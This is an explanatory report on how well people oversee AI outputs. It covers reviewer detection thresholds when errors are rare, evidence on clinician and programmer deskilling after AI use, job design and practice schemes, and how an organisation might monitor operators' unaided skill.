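These measures assume that the evidence for faulty and for correct outputs follows bell curves of equal width, so testers should also publish the raw counts.

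### When errors are rare

People may also become more reluctant to object when they seldom have reason to. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained a target, but 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. All of these studies concerned visual search, so the results may not apply to judging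 a switching plan.

If reviewers of AI outputs react in the same way, their *d′* stays at 1.39 but their threshold rises. The table shows what could happen in 10,000 real cases with 100 errors:

| Reviewers | *d′* | *c* | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 1.39 | 0.95 | 40 | 495 | 555 |
| More reluctant to object | 1.39 | 1.60 | 18 | 107 | 189 |
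| Better at telling right from wrong | 2.40 | 1.45 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The more reluctant reviewers catch fewer than half as many errors, but they also do less damage. If all mistakes are equally serious, this reluctance is sensible. Peh and colleagues, who apply signal detection to people checking AI work, note that the best threshold rises as errors become rarer. For an error rate *p*, it is:

Best *c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d′*

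In the test, where one output in five was wrong, the best threshold was 1.00, so the reviewers' 0.95 was almost ideal. In real work, the best threshold would be 3.30, at which reviewers would hardly ever object. They would catch less than one error in 10,000 cases, and the company would be paying them for almost no benefit. Unless missed errors are much more harmful than wrong objections, changing the threshold can't make these reviewers useful. Their *d′* would have to rise to about 2.4 for them to catch 40 errors and just match the AI alone.

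A test with many planted errors therefore measures ability well but may give a wrong estimate of the threshold. The company could add a second test with errors at close to their real rate. If 100 operators each reviewed 100 plans, only one of which contained a planted error, the test would still include 100 errors in total. Anthropic's trial similarly planted only one dangerous command in each session.

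A company could also keep planting a few errors in daily work, as long as the software blocks any faulty plan that an operator approves. This would measure how often operators catch errors under real conditions, but it may not help them catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read the images. Feedback after every case can even increase people's reluctance, according to Caruso and colleagues, probably because it keeps confirming that nothing was wrong. Operators need feedback to learn where the AI fails, so it may be better to discuss some of its errors after the shift.

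### Cheaper substitutes

Joint tests cost far more than questionnaires, and organisations often use a questionnaire instead, asking staff whether they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argued that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found a fairly low average correlation between how much people trusted it and how much they depended on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

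Even an accurate trust score would not show whether someone follows the AI in the right cases. A questionnaire can still help explain a test result. For example, it can show that operators ignore a good tool because an earlier version worked poorly.

Confidence and satisfaction can be even more misleading. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their rate of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, but their confidence rose by 5.7 points. AI Frontiers also describes a 2025 study by the evaluation organisation METR, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools may well save developers time, but their own estimates would still be a poor way to measure it.

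Simulated users are a more promising substitute. A language model plays the person, so a company can run thousands of conversations overnight. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's results. Chang and colleagues did better by training a simulator on part of their data from real users. On new questions, the training raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26.

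That simulator needed thousands of real conversations about the same kind of task, and simulation is supposed to avoid the need to collect them. A grid company could use simulated operators to discard weak designs early, then test the remaining ones with people. Automated runs are appropriate for measuring the AI alone, since no person's behaviour is involved.

### Do tests with students carry over to real work?

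A grid company or hospital could object that its staff differ from the people in laboratory experiments. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Staff know more and have more to lose, and they can often phone a colleague or examine the patient.

But professionals make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

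Experts do sometimes catch the AI's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses. The paper concludes that doctors overseeing the AI usually identify such errors, and that doctors and the AI together make fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any fabrications they missed. Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know where the errors are.

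The objection therefore holds for the size of an effect, but is weaker for its direction. A company can use students to find out early that a red bar draws attention away from everything around it, but it needs its own operators to find out how many faulty plans they will stop.

Trials in real workplaces instead test whether people and AI working together improve outcomes. The Swedish trial published in 2026 did this for breast cancer screening. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a hospital trial with 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. An AI read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

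No laboratory test could have established that, but the trial needed almost 16,000 patients. Its overall result also doesn't show what physicians did when the AI failed to warn them about a patient in danger. An organisation can test that beforehand by planting errors at a stage when missing one harms nobody.

Once a tool is in use, an organisation also has to observe how people work with it. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (2025) notes that hospitals lack frameworks for this and proposes combining measurements taken before the AI is introduced with observation and short, repeated surveys during work. The early measurements are the easiest part to miss, because once every operator uses the assistant, nobody can measure how well they worked without it.

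## Keeping people skilled and motivated

A joint test measures operators as they are at the time of the test. Three years later, the tool's users may include people who are out of practice, newcomers who never had any practice, and operators who have stopped looking closely because the tool is nearly always right.

This decay is hard to see in joint results. Take the 1,000 grid cases again, and suppose that operators follow the AI in 90% of the cases where only the AI is right, and hold firm in half of the cases where only they are right. Now let their own skill fade while the AI stays the same:

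| | Both right | Only AI right | Only operator right | Neither right | Operator alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the test | 740 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 914 |
| Three years later | 655 | 245 | 45 | 55 | 700 | 898 |

The operators now give 100 fewer correct answers, but the joint result has dropped by only 16. A company that tracked only the joint result might attribute the drop to chance, even though its operators now make the AI's decisions slightly worse.

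### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they began using polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). Once they had the AI, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others.

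The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the AI, because other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might explain the result. The patients also differed between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other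 differences probably remained, and that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started high, which can happen by chance alone after an unusually good period.

Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Alternatively, the workload or the new patients may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Data from similar centres that had no AI in those months would have helped to separate these explanations.

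Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have searched less actively rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget a technique practised for decades, and they were still working without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

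| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from the period before to the period after. This makes a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period. The inexperienced doctors had also gained an average of about 17 months' experience since the first period, which could have hidden a drop.

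*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a three-year study at one centre with AI in half its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that some of the researchers helped develop the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result and the Polish one could both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any effect may therefore wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors whose AI fails suddenly might still perform worse, because they would have had no time to recover. The Polish result is a warning, but no other study has confirmed it yet, and the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*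 found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

### Newcomers who never learn

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work.

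Scores seemed to depend on how programmers used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But participants chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The tasks took about an hour, and they used the assistant through a chat window. The Decoder suggests the effect could be worse with coding agents, which leave people less to do.

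Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that a similar effect appeared within 15 minutes. People solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then did three more on their own. In the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, while the others solved 74%. This gap probably overstated the effect, because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the practice round, and weak participants with AI could pass that round by copying. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, but this difference was significant only in the first experiment.

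These participants had little time to forget fractions, but they had missed some practice and had perhaps got used to quick answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens in a single session than of what years of AI use do to an established skill.

Over longer periods, the evidence is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among programmers linked to teams for the two leading international contests. The strongest programmers may use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it, or the contests may select people who use it that way.

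AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who had asked for explanations. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later had better quality measures than those taught conventionally. A trainee whose AI points out polyps still has to handle the camera and look, whereas a programmer whose AI writes the code may have nothing left to practise.

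### Motivation and meaning

People also need a reason to use the skill they have. In *Optimizing human-AI collaboration* (Eisbach, Langer and Hertel, 2023), 337 people chose job candidates with good and bad recommendations from a simulated AI. The study turned the task into a game for some participants to motivate them more, and gave some participants extra information about the recommendations' accuracy.

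Motivated people made more use of good recommendations but were not clearly better at handling bad ones. Accuracy information helped with both, and adding motivation did not improve results further. Employers therefore can't expect motivated staff to catch the AI's errors if those staff have no way of recognising them.

A tool can also make a job feel less meaningful while improving its results. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, they had seven seconds to pick an action. The AI left one, two, four or all six actions available. The correct action was always among them in the first nine rounds, but every action led to a crash in the tenth. People with only one option necessarily made the best decisions, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people who could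 choose between two. Both differences grew over the ten rounds. Enjoyment of the task did not differ.

Having two options was enough to avoid most of this loss, since people with four or six did not feel significantly more autonomous than people with two. That is an easy improvement for a designer to make. But the experiment took only about 40 minutes, and its AI never removed the right answer, so it can't show whether operators who feel less autonomous for years will check less carefully or quit.

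### Rating a job

In their 1976 *Job Characteristics Model*, work psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that people are motivated when their work feels meaningful, when they feel responsible for it, and when they learn its results. They said five features of a job create these conditions: variety, a whole task, significance, autonomy and feedback. Hamouche and colleagues describe what high, medium and low levels of each feature look like when an AI is involved.

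Here is how a regular grid operator's job might rate before and after a redesign. Before, the operator watches the assistant and picks a plan from its list, and other people carry out the plan and review it. Afterward, one operator follows each overload from the first warning to a review the next morning, and can enter their own plan for the assistant to test.

| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
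| **Variety:** different problems that need different strategies | Low: mostly monitoring and selecting | High: planning, arranging redispatch, reviewing |
| **Whole task:** planning, doing and following up | Low: one step, the choice | High: the overload from start to finish |
| **Significance:** seeing the effect of one's own work and the AI's | Medium: overloads matter, but the operator can't tell what their choice changed | High: the review compares the chosen plan with the alternatives |
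| **Autonomy:** freedom over timing, decisions and methods | Medium: a choice among the AI's plans | High for decisions, medium for timing, because the line's deadline is fixed |
| **Feedback:** clear and prompt information on one's own performance | Low: none | Medium: clear, but a day late |

The redesign takes staff time, and not every rating should be high. The research on rare errors found that prompt feedback after every case can make people more reluctant to object, so a review the next day may be better. Hamouche and colleagues also rate jobs on knowledge, where a high mark for problem solving requires that the AI provide no solutions. To get that mark, a company would have to switch off the tool's search for unfamiliar layouts, which is the reason for having the tool. The scales are still untested.

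### Practice, rotation and feedback

Regularly working without the AI may not be enough to maintain people's skills. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, and if the AI caused their decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The doctors in the three-year study also divided their time between working with and without AI, and they did not decline. To maintain skills, unaided work probably has to be deliberate practice, in which people find out what they missed.

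Real cases won't give control room operators enough unaided practice. Suppose 12 operators handle 200 difficult overloads a year, and the company has them solve every tenth one without the tool. Each operator would then get fewer than two such cases a year. Most practice has to take place in a simulator, which can also include situations an operator may meet once in a career.

Rotation spreads the practice by moving people between posts. An operator might spend one month in six planning maintenance outages, which requires devising network layouts. Rotation works only if the other post uses the skill that is fading. None of the studies described here tested rotation or a practice schedule, so a company has to find the right amount by measuring its own staff's skills.

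Feedback on outcomes has a clearer design. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, base theirs on a cycle of four phases: people have an experience, reflect on it, draw a general rule from it and try the rule out. For the overloaded line, it could go like this:

1. **Experience.** Before choosing a plan, the operator records the load they expect on the line at 14:30.
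2. **Reflection.** After the shift, the software replays the afternoon, shows where the load departed from the forecast, and asks what had led the operator to expect something else.
3. **Rule.** The operator writes one, such as "if cloud is arriving from the west, wait ten minutes before arranging redispatch".
4. **Trial.** The operator tests the rule on past afternoons in a simulator.

The trial matters because a rule based on one afternoon may be wrong. The proposal is still a concept, and some of its other functions would record where operators look and compare operators with their colleagues, which raises the same worries about surveillance as other staff profiles.

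### AI designed to teach

An AI can also teach people while they work, by giving less than the full answer. Fan describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. A version that answered freely raised practice scores by 48%, but the students who used it scored 17% lower in an exam without AI than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

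Withholding too much help can also fail. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those given only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those told what to change, and a mixture of questions and instructions worked best.

How much help is best therefore depends on the person and the case, and *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, can be used to choose it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues let the software pick one of four kinds of support for each decision: none, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. The reward can be accuracy now or accuracy later, on tasks without AI. A designer who wants both could combine them:

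Reward = chance of a correct answer now + λ × later unaided answers gained

Suppose a recommendation gives a person a 90% chance of answering correctly but teaches them nothing. An explanation alone gives an 80% chance, but leads on average to 0.3 more correct answers later. Let λ be the value of a later correct answer relative to one today. The software should choose the explanation if 0.80 + 0.3λ > 0.90, which is true when λ is above one third. The organisation should set λ, because it has to decide how many errors to accept today in exchange for skill later.

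AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments with this approach, in which 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Software trained to maximise immediate accuracy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. People working with the AI often did better than either the people or the AI alone. These results are encouraging for adaptive help, but a gain in immediate accuracy doesn't show that people learned more. A control room should in any case limit such teaching to simulators and easily reversible decisions, because operators should not be given only a hint when a line is about to trip.

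### What to monitor, and when to act

Results achieved with the AI are a poor guide to skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and their performance with AI systematically overestimated how well they did once it was gone. A company therefore has to measure people without the tool as well as with it. The limits in this table are examples:

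| What to measure | How | What should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Ten simulator cases per operator, twice a year | A group score below 75% twice in a row |
| Error catching | Planted faulty plans, at close to the real error rate | A lower catch rate than the safety calculations assume |
| Newcomers' progress | The same simulator cases at the start and after a year | No improvement, or a score below the minimum for working alone |
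| Attention | Time spent checking each plan | Shorter checks together with more missed errors |
| Motivation | The five job ratings and a short survey, once a year | Any rating that falls to low |

Shorter checks alone may only mean that people have become more efficient, which is why the table pairs them with missed errors.

The limit for unaided skill should leave time to respond. In the example at the start of this section, the pair becomes worse than the AI alone when operators' own accuracy falls to about 71%, so a limit of 75% gives some warning. The limit also has to allow for chance. If 12 operators do ten cases each and their true accuracy is still 80%, the group will score below 75% about 7% of the time, but twice in a row only about once in 200 pairs of rounds. If their true accuracy has fallen to 70%, the group will score below 75% in both rounds about three times in four.

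The company should decide in advance how to respond. For the next three months, it might have operators draft their own plan before seeing the tool's, or it might delay newcomers' access to the tool until they pass. It should also introduce the tool in one region before the others. If skill then falls only in that region, the tool is a much more likely cause than a hard winter or a staff shortage that affected every region.

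### Which skills may lapse

Keeping every skill alive would be wasteful. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and nobody trains them to use one in case calculators fail. In a comment on the Polish study published by the Science Media Centre, one expert summed up the case for letting a skill lapse as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but countered that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale.

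The argument holds only if the AI brings a worthwhile benefit, since without one there is no reason to accept even a small risk to skill. In Poland, detection with AI was no higher than before AI was introduced. In Norway, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Zhou's hospital in California tried a similar system, saw no significant benefit and stopped using it.

Where a tool does add something, people can safely let a skill lapse only if they have a reliable fallback for when the tool fails and do not need the skill to check the tool's work.

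A fallback has to be independent of the tool, because a second copy of the same model will make the same error from the same faulty forecast. It also has to be available in time, so phoning a retired expert is no use when only ten minutes are left to act. And it has to work well enough for as long as a failure might last.

The condition about checking is easier to overlook, and it can matter more. In the example, operators' unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. If the tool is out of service for ten of 1,000 cases, the decline causes about one extra error in those ten and about 16 in the other 990, where the tool works and operators are supposed to correct its mistakes. An error during an outage may do much more damage, but a company that prepares only for outages will miss most of the extra errors.

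Calculating power flows by hand meets both conditions, because operators have a separate simulator and don't need the arithmetic to judge a plan. Finding polyps doesn't meet the condition about checking, because the AI marks only the polyps it has found, and a doctor must be able to find polyps unaided to catch the ones it missed.

Devising network layouts falls in between. Without the tool, operators can fall back on a familiar layout or pay for redispatch, and the simulator can test whether a plan obeys the N-1 rule. But operators still have to notice when a plan depends on a line that is still under repair, or when an obvious remedy is missing from the list. A grid company could let operators become slower at devising layouts, as long as they practise enough to recognise a bad one. It also needs a few people who can still devise layouts well, to train newcomers and judge the next version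 of the tool.
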